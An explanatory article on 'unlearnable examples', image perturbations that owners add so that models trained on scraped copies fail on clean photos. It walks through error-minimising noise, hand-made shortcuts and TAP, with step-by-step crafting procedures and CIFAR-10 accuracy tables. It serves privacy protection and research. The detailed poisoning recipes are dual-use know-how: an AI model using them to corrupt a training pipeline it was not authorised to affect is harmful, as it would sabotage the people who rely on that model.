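# Protecting images from AI training with imperceptible perturbations, and whether this stops models from converging

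## What protecting images from training means, and what it means for training to converge

An unlearnable example is an image that its owner has altered slightly before publishing it, so that a model trained on many such images performs badly on ordinary ones. The alteration, called a perturbation, changes each pixel value by a small amount, and people notice little or nothing. It is meant to make copies of the image worthless as training material, though anyone can still copy it.

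Two neighbouring techniques are easy to confuse with this one. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model that already exists, and an adversarial attack fools a finished model by altering the picture it has to classify. Unlearnable examples act earlier than either, on the training data itself, as Li, Chen and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025). The same technique also goes by the names availability attack, generalisation attack and delusive attack, according to Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*

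People with personal photos online, artists and companies might all want to protect images from training. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes companies that scrape the web for portraits, train face recognition on them and sell access to police or private customers. Fawkes, a program that perturbs portraits to disrupt such systems, had been downloaded more than 500,000 times by April 2021. Artists have related tools, such as Glaze, against image generators that imitate a style. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, cites lawsuits such as *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in 2023, as a sign of how little control creators keep once a picture enters a training pipeline. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) considers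 a social media company that must show its users' images publicly but does not want competitors to train on them. The company case has shaped the experiments more than the others, because a company can perturb every image it releases, while a private person controls only a handful of the images in someone else's collection.

### The owner and the trainer

Suppose an owner publishes 50,000 labelled photos, as many as in the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as dogs, ships and frogs. A trainer scrapes them all and uses them without permission to build a model that sorts new photos into the same ten classes. The new photos come from other people and are clean, meaning the owner has not altered them.

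The owner has the original images and their labels and can run any computation on them before release, but does not know the trainer's model. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the owner does not know the model's architecture, starting values or training routine. The trainer chooses all three, and has the protected images and their labels but not the originals. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 187 papers on this and related subjects, also allows the trainer to use ordinary techniques such as data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

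The trainer has the advantage of moving second, because the owner cannot improve the perturbation once the photos are out. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes released examples as "no longer amendable by the defender". The trainer can study the protection, or keep the photos and wait for a model it doesn't work against. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a face-recognition model that appeared in March 2021, whose designers had not been trying to defeat Fawkes. The owner would probably not find out that the protection had failed, since the trainer's model is usually private.

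This set-up, like most of the literature, assumes that the trainer uses each image exactly as released. That favors the owner, because a real pipeline crops, resizes and compresses images. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) is an attempt to do without this assumption in face recognition.

### How a model learns from labelled photos

A CIFAR-10 photo is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values for each pixel, so a computer stores it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The model is a long formula that turns this list into ten probabilities, one per class. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than guesses.

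Training uses a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If a photo's label is "dog" and the model gave "dog" a probability of 10%, the loss on that photo is about 2.3. At 90% it is about 0.1, and at 100% it would be zero.

For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The list of all these rates is the gradient. The training program then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

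$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, scales the step. With a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter at 0.50 moves to 0.48. In practice, the program computes each gradient on a small batch of photos. With batches of 500, one pass through the 50,000 photos (an epoch) takes 100 updates. The 100 epochs that Ye and colleagues use therefore take 10,000 updates.

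Training accuracy is the share of training photos that the model classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly among clean photos it hasn't seen; CIFAR-10 includes 10,000 test photos for this. With ten equally common classes, random guessing scores about 10%. The trainer can track training accuracy during training, but needs clean photos to measure clean accuracy. If the trainer holds back some of the scraped photos as a test set, those photos are protected too, so the result isn't clean accuracy.

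### Two senses of convergence

To say that training has converged can mean that the training loss has fallen and settled, so that further updates change little. This is convergence of the optimisation. It concerns the training photos only, and it holds whatever rule the model has learned. People also use the word for something more ambitious, namely that training has ended in a model that works on clean images too. That is convergence to a useful solution. In ordinary training the two tend to arrive together, and there is little reason to keep them apart. Protected images can separate them, as two sketched training curves show (T is training accuracy, C is clean accuracy, and the loss falls as T rises):

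```
Trained on clean photos             Trained on protected photos

100% |      ____________ T          100% |      ____________ T
     |    _/  __________ C               |    _/
     |   /  _/                           |   /
     |  /  /                             |  /
     | /  /                              | /
 10% |/  /                           10% |/_________________ C
     +------------------ epochs          +------------------ epochs
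```

You could not tell the two runs apart from the T curves alone. The shapes are schematic, but the end points on the right are close to what Fowl and colleagues measured for their protection method, TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning). They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on protected CIFAR-10 photos. It classified 99.99% of those photos correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean versions of the same photos, which is worse than guessing. When trained on clean photos, the same network classified 94.56% of unseen photos correctly. Unfamiliar subjects cannot explain the 6.16%, because the model had already seen those pictures in protected form and only the perturbation had been removed.

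*Fawkes* (2020), the paper behind the program, describes the same situation for faces. The recogniser correctly identifies the user in the altered photos it was trained on, so its maker sees nothing wrong, but it misidentifies the user as somebody else in surveillance footage.

The ambiguity matters because Ye and colleagues write of TAP that "parameters continue to update but the model does not converge". This is plainly true in the second sense, but in the first it is hard to reconcile with a model that fits 99.99% of its training photos. Zhang and colleagues are more careful in their survey when they discuss methods that plant a shortcut (an easy signal that reveals the label). They write that the goal of these methods is "not to stop training from converging" but to make the learned rule fail on clean images.

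Formal definitions also use the second sense. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues call a dataset unlearnable if, with probability at least 1 − α, a model trained on it scores no higher than τ on test data from the original source. The owner wants both α and τ to be as small as possible. The definition doesn't include training loss, so a dataset can still count as unlearnable when a model converges fully on the protected photos.

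### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Adversarial examples suggest that an invisible change to an image could have such a large effect. An adversarial example is a picture with a faint perturbation computed to make a trained network give the wrong answer, while people see no difference. Such perturbations exist for almost any input, and one computed on one network often also causes errors in another that someone else trained independently. The image's owner relies on this property, called transfer, because they don't have access to the trainer's network.

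Tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a model's output. A simple model might score "dog" by multiplying each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, and every pixel value moves by only 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score drops by about 4.6, which can easily be enough to change the answer. Deep networks are more complicated, but they are similarly sensitive.

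The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far each value in the image may move. The usual setting is 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately (an $\ell_\infty$ bound), so the owner may change every value by the full 8 steps at once. Whether people can see the change depends on the picture, and "imperceptible" is more a convention than a measurement. Fowl and colleagues reserve the phrase "almost imperceptible" for half that budget, 4/255.

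The direction of the change matters much more than its size. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise within the 8/255 budget to the CIFAR-10 training photos, clean accuracy fell only from 94.56% to 90.52%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to find a harmful direction. It uses the gradient again, but now the parameters stay fixed and the pixels move:

1. Compute, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the network's loss.
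2. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Put any value that has left its permitted range back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat, often for dozens or hundreds of steps.

With steps of size 1, the pixel at 120 might go to 121, then 122, up to 128. The next step would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128. Strictly, this is ascent, since the loss goes up. The same procedure can instead lower the loss for a chosen wrong class, which pulls the picture towards that class. In their earlier paper, Fowl and colleagues observe that most pixels end up changed by the maximum allowed, which is 8 when the budget is 8.

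### The owner's problem as a formula

PGD needs a finished network to work against, and on the day of release the trainer's network does not exist yet. The owner has to choose perturbations that will shape a future model. Both of the 2021 papers by Fowl and colleagues write this as a problem on two levels:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big] \quad \text{with } |\delta| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value}$$

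$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{50{,}000} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The lower line describes the trainer's search for the parameters $\theta(\delta)$ that make the total loss on the protected photos as small as possible. $F$ is the model, $x_i$ is the i-th photo, $y_i$ is its label and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that the owner added to it. The parameters the trainer finds depend on these perturbations. The upper line describes the owner's search for perturbations that make the trained model perform as badly as possible on clean photos $x$ with labels $y$, drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the same source as the originals.

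The lower line assumes that the optimisation converges. In this formula, the trainer succeeds completely in training on the protected photos, and the owner tries to make that success worthless. The formula does not describe an owner who tries to stop the training loss from falling.

For simple models such as support vector machines, the lower problem has an exact solution, which early work on poisoned training data used. Deep networks have no such solution. The owner in the running case has 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, pixel values to set. To improve them by a single gradient step, the owner must work out how each one affects the finished model by tracing its influence back through all 10,000 updates of the trainer's run. That step changes the perturbations, which would change the run, so the owner must repeat the calculation for the next step. Fowl and colleagues call the direct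 solution intractable for this reason.

That verdict is now partly out of date. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute exact gradients through an entire training run, even for models with billions of parameters. The naive method stores every intermediate result, which takes terabytes even for a toy problem. Their method stores a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them. By their formula, a run of 10,000 updates could need about 40 checkpoints and five passes through training for each gradient.

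With standard training routines, the gradient was often infinite and gave little guidance, because tiny changes to the data affected training erratically. Engstrom and colleagues had to modify the network and its training to make these effects smoother. They could then alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and reduce accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to 78%. When they used the same altered images in an ordinary training run, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a smaller drop but still a large one for altering 2.5% of the data. As it stands, this is not a protection method, because there was no limit on how visible the alterations could be, and the calculation requires a training procedure fixed in advance, which the image owner does not know.

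Owners therefore use approximations. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), which uses unlearnable CIFAR-10 images as a test case, follows earlier work in training a second network to generate the perturbations. The owner then optimizes that network's parameters instead of millions of separate pixel values. TAP drops the lower problem and runs PGD against one fixed model that the owner has already trained on clean photos.

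## Choosing how training should fail: no gradient, wrong features or a shortcut

An owner who cannot solve the two-level problem directly has to choose an easier target for the perturbation, and this choice determines how the trainer's model should fail. The perturbation can remove the gradient, so that training on the photos does not update the model. It can make the model learn features that belong to another class. Or it can add a shortcut that the model learns instead of the picture's content. A few methods approximate the two-level problem instead.

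### Removing the gradient

A model learns nothing from photos that produce no gradient. The gradient can vanish because the model is stuck at a high loss that no small change to its weights would lower, or because the loss is already close to zero and the optimisation has converged.

TensorClog, which Shen, Zhu and Ma published in 2019, aims for the stuck state by searching for perturbations that make the training gradient vanish, so that a network cannot train properly on the photos. As Fowl and colleagues point out in the first of their two 2021 papers, TensorClog assumes that the trainer starts from a ready-made network that the photo owner also has, and keeps most of it frozen. This assumption matters because the gradient depends on the network's parameters as well as on the photo. A perturbation that removes the gradient at one setting of the parameters may not remove it at another,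 and a network trained from scratch passes through thousands of settings.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, took the other route with error-minimising noise, and Li and colleagues date the whole field from that paper. The noise makes each photo so easy to classify that the loss on it is nearly zero. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the model's output for the correct class is the gap between the probability the model gave and 100%. A model that gives "dog" 10% on a photo of a dog has a gap of 0.9. At 99% the gap is 0.01, and the photo hardly moves the parameters any more. To find such noise, the owner trains a network $f$ of their own and solves

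$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters and the inner one adjusts the pixels, both to lower the same loss. The formula does not include the loss on clean photos, so poor accuracy on them is a side effect that the owner hopes for.

For CIFAR-10, with a separate perturbation for every photo, the algorithm alternates between the two minimisations:

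1. Take an untrained ResNet-18 and train it for ten batches on the photos with their current perturbations.
2. Freeze the parameters. For every photo, take 20 PGD steps that lower the loss, each a tenth of the budget in size, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Measure the network's error on all the protected photos. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 1.

Huang and colleagues keep step 1 short on purpose. A network trained for longer would presumably learn to recognise the photos by their content, leaving little error for the noise to remove.

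The owner can also compute one perturbation per class and add it to every photo of that class. CIFAR-10 then needs ten perturbations instead of 50,000. Huang and colleagues computed them from a fifth of the photos in about 10% of normal training time, compared with 60% for per-image noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed photos had a clean accuracy of 16.42%, compared with 19.93% for per-image noise. However, per-class noise is easy to find. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, note that a trainer can recover it by averaging all the photos of a class, since the pictures blur together and the shared pattern remains. To counter this, owners can use more than one pattern per class. When Huang and colleagues gave each photo one of two patterns for its class at random, clean accuracy was still only 25.41%.

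Per-image error-minimising noise is designed to remove the gradient, but it ends up working, at least in large part, as a shortcut. Huang and colleagues wrote that the noise has no explicit correlation with the label, and that the model ignores the photos because their error is low. But the trainer's network starts from its own random parameters and gives the correct label a probability of about 10%, so its gradient is large at first, and the loss falls only as the network learns something. To test what it learns, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, moved each perturbation onto a randomly chosen photo and kept the label that went with the perturbation. A ResNet-18 trained on photos with error-minimising noise gave that label 48.97% of the time, while a network trained on clean photos gave it 9.97% of the time, about as often as chance. The first network had therefore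 learned to predict labels from the noise.

### Wrong features and shortcuts

Alternatively, the owner can leave the gradient intact but make the model learn the wrong features, for instance by adding faint frog features to a photo that keeps the label "dog". The main method of this kind, TAP, uses adversarial examples as training images.

A shortcut only has to be easier to learn than the picture; it does not have to resemble any class. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a simple way to measure how easy a perturbation is to learn. They subtracted each clean photo from its protected version to isolate the perturbation, then gave the perturbation the photo's label. Next, they fitted a linear model, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the perturbation's 3,072 values. The perturbations are linearly separable if such a model can sort them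 by class without error.

The linear model reached a training accuracy of 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 photos and 100% on error-minimising noise. It also reached 100% on the perturbations from DeepConfuse and neural tangent attacks, two methods described below, and from the version of TAP that pulls each photo towards a chosen wrong class. On perturbations from the version of TAP that only pushes photos away from their own class, it reached 91.5%. A linear model with 3,072 inputs cannot fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 patterns, so the per-image noise must be correlated with the label. The owners' algorithms had encoded the class in the noise in a simple form, although they were not designed to do so.

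The figure for clean photos depends on how one fits the model. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) gives 46.53%, and *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives 53.88%. The gap to 100% is large in every case, which is a drawback for the owner because a trainer can use it to detect that a dataset is protected.

### Building a shortcut by hand

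If separable noise is what does the damage, an owner could skip the optimisation and write the code directly. Yu and colleagues did this. For 32-by-32 photos their construction goes as follows:

1. Picture a cube in 25 dimensions and assign each class a different corner of it. A point in this space is a list of 25 numbers.
2. For each photo, draw 25 random numbers from a normal distribution, mix them with a random matrix that belongs to the class, and add the coordinates of the corner. Every photo now has its own point, somewhere near the corner of its class.
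3. Turn each of the 25 numbers into a flat patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Lay the patches out in a five-by-five grid, which measures 40 by 40 pixels, and crop it to 32 by 32.
4. Scale the pattern down and add it to the photo.

If the cube is large enough compared with the random scatter, a flat surface can separate any two classes, so the patterns are linearly separable by design. Yu and colleagues limit the patterns' size in an unusual way, restricting the root-mean-square change over the whole image to 6/255, so some values may change by more than that if others change by less.

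A ResNet-18 trained on these photos reached only 13.54% accuracy on clean images. Computing the perturbations took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor and used only the photos' labels and dimensions. The elaborate optimisation in other methods is therefore probably not essential to their effect on a standard training run.

Linear separability is not sufficient for a perturbation to protect images, although Yu and colleagues concluded that it is. When they left out the patches in step 3 and used 3,072 separate numbers, the patterns were just as separable, but ordinary cropping and flipping during training kept clean accuracy high. Random noise with one fixed pattern per class is separable too. In 2022 tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, this noise cut the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 to 18.45%, but a VGG-19, another common image classifier, still reached 81.98%. The pattern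 must be easy for networks to learn and must survive the trainer's normal handling of the photos.

Perturbations also don't have to be linearly separable to work, as autoregressive noise, the method of that 2022 paper, shows. It fills the image from the top left, and each new value is a weighted sum of the eight values before it in a three-by-three window. The class determines the eight weights, with a separate set for each colour channel. The algorithm fills the first two rows and columns with random values, so every photo gets different noise, and discards those rows and columns at the end. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear model can classify only 39.58% of these perturbations, a smaller share than of the clean photos. But a small filter made of the eight weights and a −1 gives exactly zero everywhere on noise from its own class. Convolutional networks, the usual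 kind for images, are built from such filters, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer one by hand so that it classified the noise perfectly. Clean accuracy fell to 11.75% for a ResNet-18. The weights for the ten classes also worked unchanged on two other ten-class datasets.

Other shortcuts use a single pixel or a blur. Wu and colleagues change one pixel, at the same place and to the same colour in every photo of a class. For each class, they try all 8,192 combinations of 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours (each channel fully on or off), and keep the one that differs from the original photos by a large and steady amount. This brought a ResNet-18's accuracy down to 15.56%. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs each class with its own random filter, generated from a secret key, and the network learns to recognise the blur. The network's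 clean accuracy was 18.48%.

Neither method stays within the usual budget. A pixel that goes from black to white changes by 255 steps, and the blur can change values along edges by a lot. The blur needs to exceed the budget to work. When Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, limited it to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the blurred photos reached 87.45% accuracy on clean ones, close to the 91.45% it reached after training on clean photos.

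The method that Liu and colleagues themselves propose, PIL, puts the finding about linear models to direct use. The owner trains a linear classifier $f$ on the clean photos, which is quick, and then uses PGD-like steps to find a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the following sum small:

$$0.9\,\mathcal{L}(f(\delta),\,y)\;+\;0.1\,D\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term is low when the linear classifier can predict the label from the perturbation alone. $D$ measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the altered photo are from 10% for every class, so the second term is low when the classifier can infer little about the class from the photo. The owner subtracts the perturbation and publishes $x-\delta$. A deep network trained on these photos learns to associate the subtracted pattern with the label. PIL keeps to the 8/255 budget, and a ResNet-18 trained on its photos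 had 12.77% accuracy on clean images.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the test of moving perturbations between photos. The photo's content had almost no effect on the networks' predictions, which matched the perturbation 94.10% of the time for Yu and colleagues' hand-made patches, 96.60% for PIL and 99.52% for autoregressive noise.

### Approximating the two-level problem

Three methods keep the original goal and approximate the part that is too expensive to compute.

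Gradient alignment, from the first 2021 paper by Fowl and colleagues, replaces the whole training run with the direction of a single update. The owner takes a network trained on clean photos and computes the gradient that would make it worse at them. For this they use a reversed loss, $\mathcal{L}' = -\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, so that the loss is low when $p$ is low. Then they adjust the perturbations until the ordinary training gradient on the protected photos points the same way:

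$$\min_{\delta}\ \ 1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}'(\text{clean photos}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{protected photos})\big)$$

If the two gradients stayed aligned throughout training, every step the trainer took to fit the protected photos would make the model worse on clean ones. But the owner can only align them at the one parameter setting they have, and the results suggest that the alignment is fragile. Clean accuracy was 36.83% when the trainer used the owner's architecture and training routine, and 55.34% when the trainer used the same architecture with a different routine.

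*Learning to Confuse* (2019) introduced DeepConfuse, which trains an auto-encoder to produce the perturbations. In each round, the owner trains a stand-in for the trainer's classifier for a few steps on the current protected photos, then updates the auto-encoder so that this classifier does worse on clean photos. Fowl and colleagues estimate in the TAP paper that this takes five to seven days on a GPU, even for simple datasets.

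Neural tangent attacks use a mathematical result about very wide networks to avoid the training run. A formula called the neural tangent kernel describes how such a network changes during training, so the owner can calculate what it would predict afterwards and choose perturbations that make those predictions wrong. Real networks are not that wide, so this is also an approximation. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, consider this the first well-known method of its kind for an owner who does not know the trainer's model. Their experiments show that several newer methods protect data better.

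### How the methods compare

In the TAP paper, Fowl and colleagues compared most of the early methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues ran another comparison in 2026, with ordinary cropping and flipping during training, which includes two methods not mentioned so far. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adapts error-minimising noise to withstand adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs the photos again at every step. SEP, or self-ensemble protection, computes its perturbations against several saved stages of a network's training instead of one finished network. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent.

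| Protection | Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56 | 91.45 |
| Random noise | 90.52 | – |
| TensorClog | 84.24 | – |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67 | – |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10 | – |
| Neural tangent attack | – | 30.22 |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85 | 24.82 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | – | 23.24 |
| Hand-made patches | – | 23.92 |
| Autoregressive noise | – | 17.57 |
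| PIL | – | 12.87 |
| SEP | – | 8.94 |
| TAP | 6.25 | 19.11 |

The 2021 column is mainly of historical interest. TAP clearly had the best result, but the paper reporting the comparison also proposed TAP, and the comparison put TensorClog at a disadvantage. TensorClog's 84.24% first appeared in the alignment paper, where Fowl and colleagues had rebuilt the method's objective inside their own procedure because the original was meant for a different setting. Yu and colleagues report 48.07% for TensorClog, which would make it slightly better than gradient alignment rather than nearly useless.

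TAP's figure is unstable too. It was 6.25% in 2021 and 19.11% in 2026, and in the same 2026 tests it rose to 35.90% when the trainer used no cropping or flipping. A change in the trainer's routine can therefore shift one method's figure by more than the gap between most of its rivals. The hand-made patches also did worse in 2026 than the 13.54% Yu and colleagues had measured, perhaps partly because Liu and colleagues limited the total change to about three quarters of its original size. A difference like the one between 12.87% and 17.57% is therefore weak evidence of which method would work better against an unknown trainer.

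The two columns do support a coarser ranking. Methods that approximate the two-level problem ranked below error-minimising noise, TAP and the better shortcuts, although their objective is more principled and they often need more computation. Results for face recognition are similar. When 50 of more than 10,000 people were protected, a model recognised them in 16% of clean photos after error-minimising noise, 13.6% after hand-made patches and 8% after TAP, compared with more than 80% for unprotected people.

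### What each design asks of the owner

Several designs are so close in accuracy that their practical requirements may matter more. Liu and colleagues measured the times below for protecting all of CIFAR-10.

| Method | Needed besides the photo and its label | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | A collection of photos to train a network alongside the noise | 28 minutes |
| TAP | A network already trained on clean photos | 11 hours |
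| PIL | A linear classifier trained on clean photos | 41 seconds |
| Autoregressive noise | Nothing | 4 hours |
| Class-wise blur | A secret key | 9 seconds |
| Hand-made patches | Nothing | 2.5 seconds |

Other measurements of TAP's computing time range from half an hour, reported by Sadasivan and colleagues, to six hours on four graphics processors, reported by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues in 2022. The order of magnitude depends on hardware and settings, but nobody disputes that hand-made shortcuts take far less computation.

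TAP can work on one photo at a time, so a company with a trained network can protect each upload as it arrives. Fowl and colleagues argue that error-minimising noise lacks this advantage because it needs the entire training set at once. That is true of the per-image algorithm as Huang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, but they also showed ways to avoid this requirement. They computed per-class noise on ImageNet, a much larger public collection, and applied it to CIFAR-10 after matching the classes by eye, which brought clean accuracy down to around 10%. For the face experiment, they used photos of 100 celebrities to make noise for 50 other people. A private person with no large collection could do something similar, though a shortcut such as autoregressive noise would not require a network at all.

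All of these methods use labels, and shortcuts are the most vulnerable when the trainer divides the images into different classes than the owner did. If the owner adds the same pattern to every dog photo and the trainer wants to tell breeds apart, the pattern cannot help the model distinguish them, so it has to learn from the dogs themselves. Merging classes is less of a problem for the owner. If the trainer only wants to separate animals from vehicles, each pattern still corresponds to one class. The ImageNet experiment fits this, since its classes are narrower than those of CIFAR-10 and the noise still worked, although the networks learned some useful features in the first epoch. Huang and colleagues also protected the ship photos from CIFAR-10 and added them as an extra class to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A network trained on the mixture reached 60% accuracy on clean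 ships early on, but by the end of training it could no longer recognise them. The owner therefore does not need to know the trainer's full list of classes, but does need to guess which photos the trainer will group together.

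## Making the perturbation with the TAP method

With TAP, the owner perturbs a photo of a dog until a trained network classifies it as something else, but publishes it with the label "dog". Fowl and colleagues called this adversarial poisoning. Other researchers later introduced the name TAP, which is a little misleading. Only one of the method's two versions has a target, which is a wrong class that the owner assigns to each photo. In other work on data poisoning, a targeted attack also usually means one that makes a model fail on a chosen test picture, which TAP does not attempt.

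The class-targeted version started as a side experiment. *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper that preceded the main one, presented only the untargeted version as its method and used the class-targeted one only in an appendix, to see how the trained models go wrong. Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues later described the class-targeted attack as their most powerful one in *adversarial poisons*, the notes to their published code.

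### The procedure

For CIFAR-10, the class-targeted version goes as follows:

1. Train a network on clean photos with their correct labels. This is the crafting model. Fowl and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and trained it for 40 epochs.
2. Freeze its parameters. From now on only the photos change.
3. Assign a wrong class to every class. Fowl and colleagues number the classes from 0 to 9 and move each one on by three places, starting again at 0 after 9. Dogs (5) get ships (8), and ships get automobiles (1).
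4. For every photo, run 250 steps of PGD that make the crafting model more confident that the photo shows the assigned class. At each step, shift or mirror the photo at random before the crafting model processes it.
5. Keep the original label and release the photo.

The assignment in step 3 is a permutation without a fixed point, so no class is its own target and no two classes share a target. If a class were its own target, the perturbations would make its photos easier to recognise. If two classes shared a target, the same features would appear under two labels and would predict neither reliably. In this example, the owner adds ship features only to photos labelled "dog", so a network that learns this connection will tend to classify a clean photo of a ship as a dog.

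The random changes in step 4 prepare the perturbation for the trainer's data augmentation. A pattern that only works when every pixel is in its original place would lose its effect once the trainer crops or flips the photo. The owner therefore needs to know how each original pixel affects the crafting model's output after a shift or a flip. The program can calculate this if it performs the shift or flip as an operation that a gradient can pass through, which is why the technique is called differentiable augmentation.

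The untargeted version skips step 3. In step 4 it pushes the photo away from its own class, in whatever direction works best.

### The objectives and a single pixel

Both versions use the frozen parameters of the crafting model, written θ*. The untargeted version raises the loss on the true class:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i}\ \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i)$$

The class-targeted version lowers the loss on the assigned class $g(y_i)$:

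$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i}\ \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i))$$

In both, no value of any $\delta_i$ may exceed the budget ε. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection*, write one step of the class-targeted version like this, leaving out the augmentation:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F(x^{(t)};\theta^*),\,g(y))\big)\Big)$$

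Here $x^{(t)}$ is the photo after $t$ steps, α is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection back into the budget. The untargeted version uses $y$ instead of $g(y)$ and a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

In this example, one colour value in a photo of a dog is originally 200. With a budget of 8, it may end anywhere from 192 to 208. The search starts from a random perturbation that puts it at 197, and each step has size 3. The gradients below are invented.

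| Step | Value before | Gradient of the "ship" loss | Value after the move | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | +0.004 | 194 | 194 |
| 2 | 194 | +0.0002 | 191 | 192 |
| 3 | 192 | −0.001 | 195 | 195 |
| 4 | 195 | +0.002 | 192 | 192 |

In step 1, raising the value would raise the loss on "ship", so the program lowers the value. The gradient in step 2 is twenty times smaller, but the value changes by the same amount because the formula uses only the gradient's sign. In step 3, the direction reverses because the other 3,071 values in the photo have also changed, which alters this one's effect on the loss.

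### Why a frozen model makes the problem tractable

In the two-level problem, the trained parameters θ(δ) depend on all the perturbations. TAP replaces θ(δ) with the constant θ*. Each term of the sum then contains the perturbation of only one photo, so the problem with 154 million unknowns splits into 50,000 separate problems with 3,072 unknowns each. The owner can solve them in any order and on different machines.

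Crafting the perturbations still takes about as much computation as 20 training runs. According to Chen and colleagues, the original settings run the 250 steps eight times for each photo. For CIFAR-10, that is 100 million gradient calculations on single photos, while training for 100 epochs takes 5 million. Taking 250 steps on the two-level problem itself would require as much computation as roughly 1,250 training runs, at about five runs per gradient, the figure that follows from the metagradient method of Engstrom and colleagues.

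With TAP, the owner gives up any direct connection between the objective and the goal. The formulas contain neither the trainer's network nor its accuracy on clean photos. They only measure whether the crafting model misclassifies the protected photos, and the owner hopes that a different network, trained on these photos from scratch, will learn the wrong rule. The usual reason for expecting this is that networks trained on similar photos come to rely on similar non-robust features, which are faint patterns that help to classify an image but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A perturbation that adds ship features for one network would then also add them for others. This argument is plausible, but it isn't derived from the two-level problem, and the evidence for TAP is experimental.

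### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with TAP. Its accuracy on clean images was 6.25% with the untargeted version of TAP and 7.25% with the class-targeted version, compared with 94.56% after training on clean images.

The trainer's architecture made little difference. The workshop paper gives results for five networks, all trained on untargeted perturbations that Fowl and colleagues had crafted on a ResNet-18:

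| Trainer's network | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 7.03 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.16 |
| VGG-19 | 10.98 |

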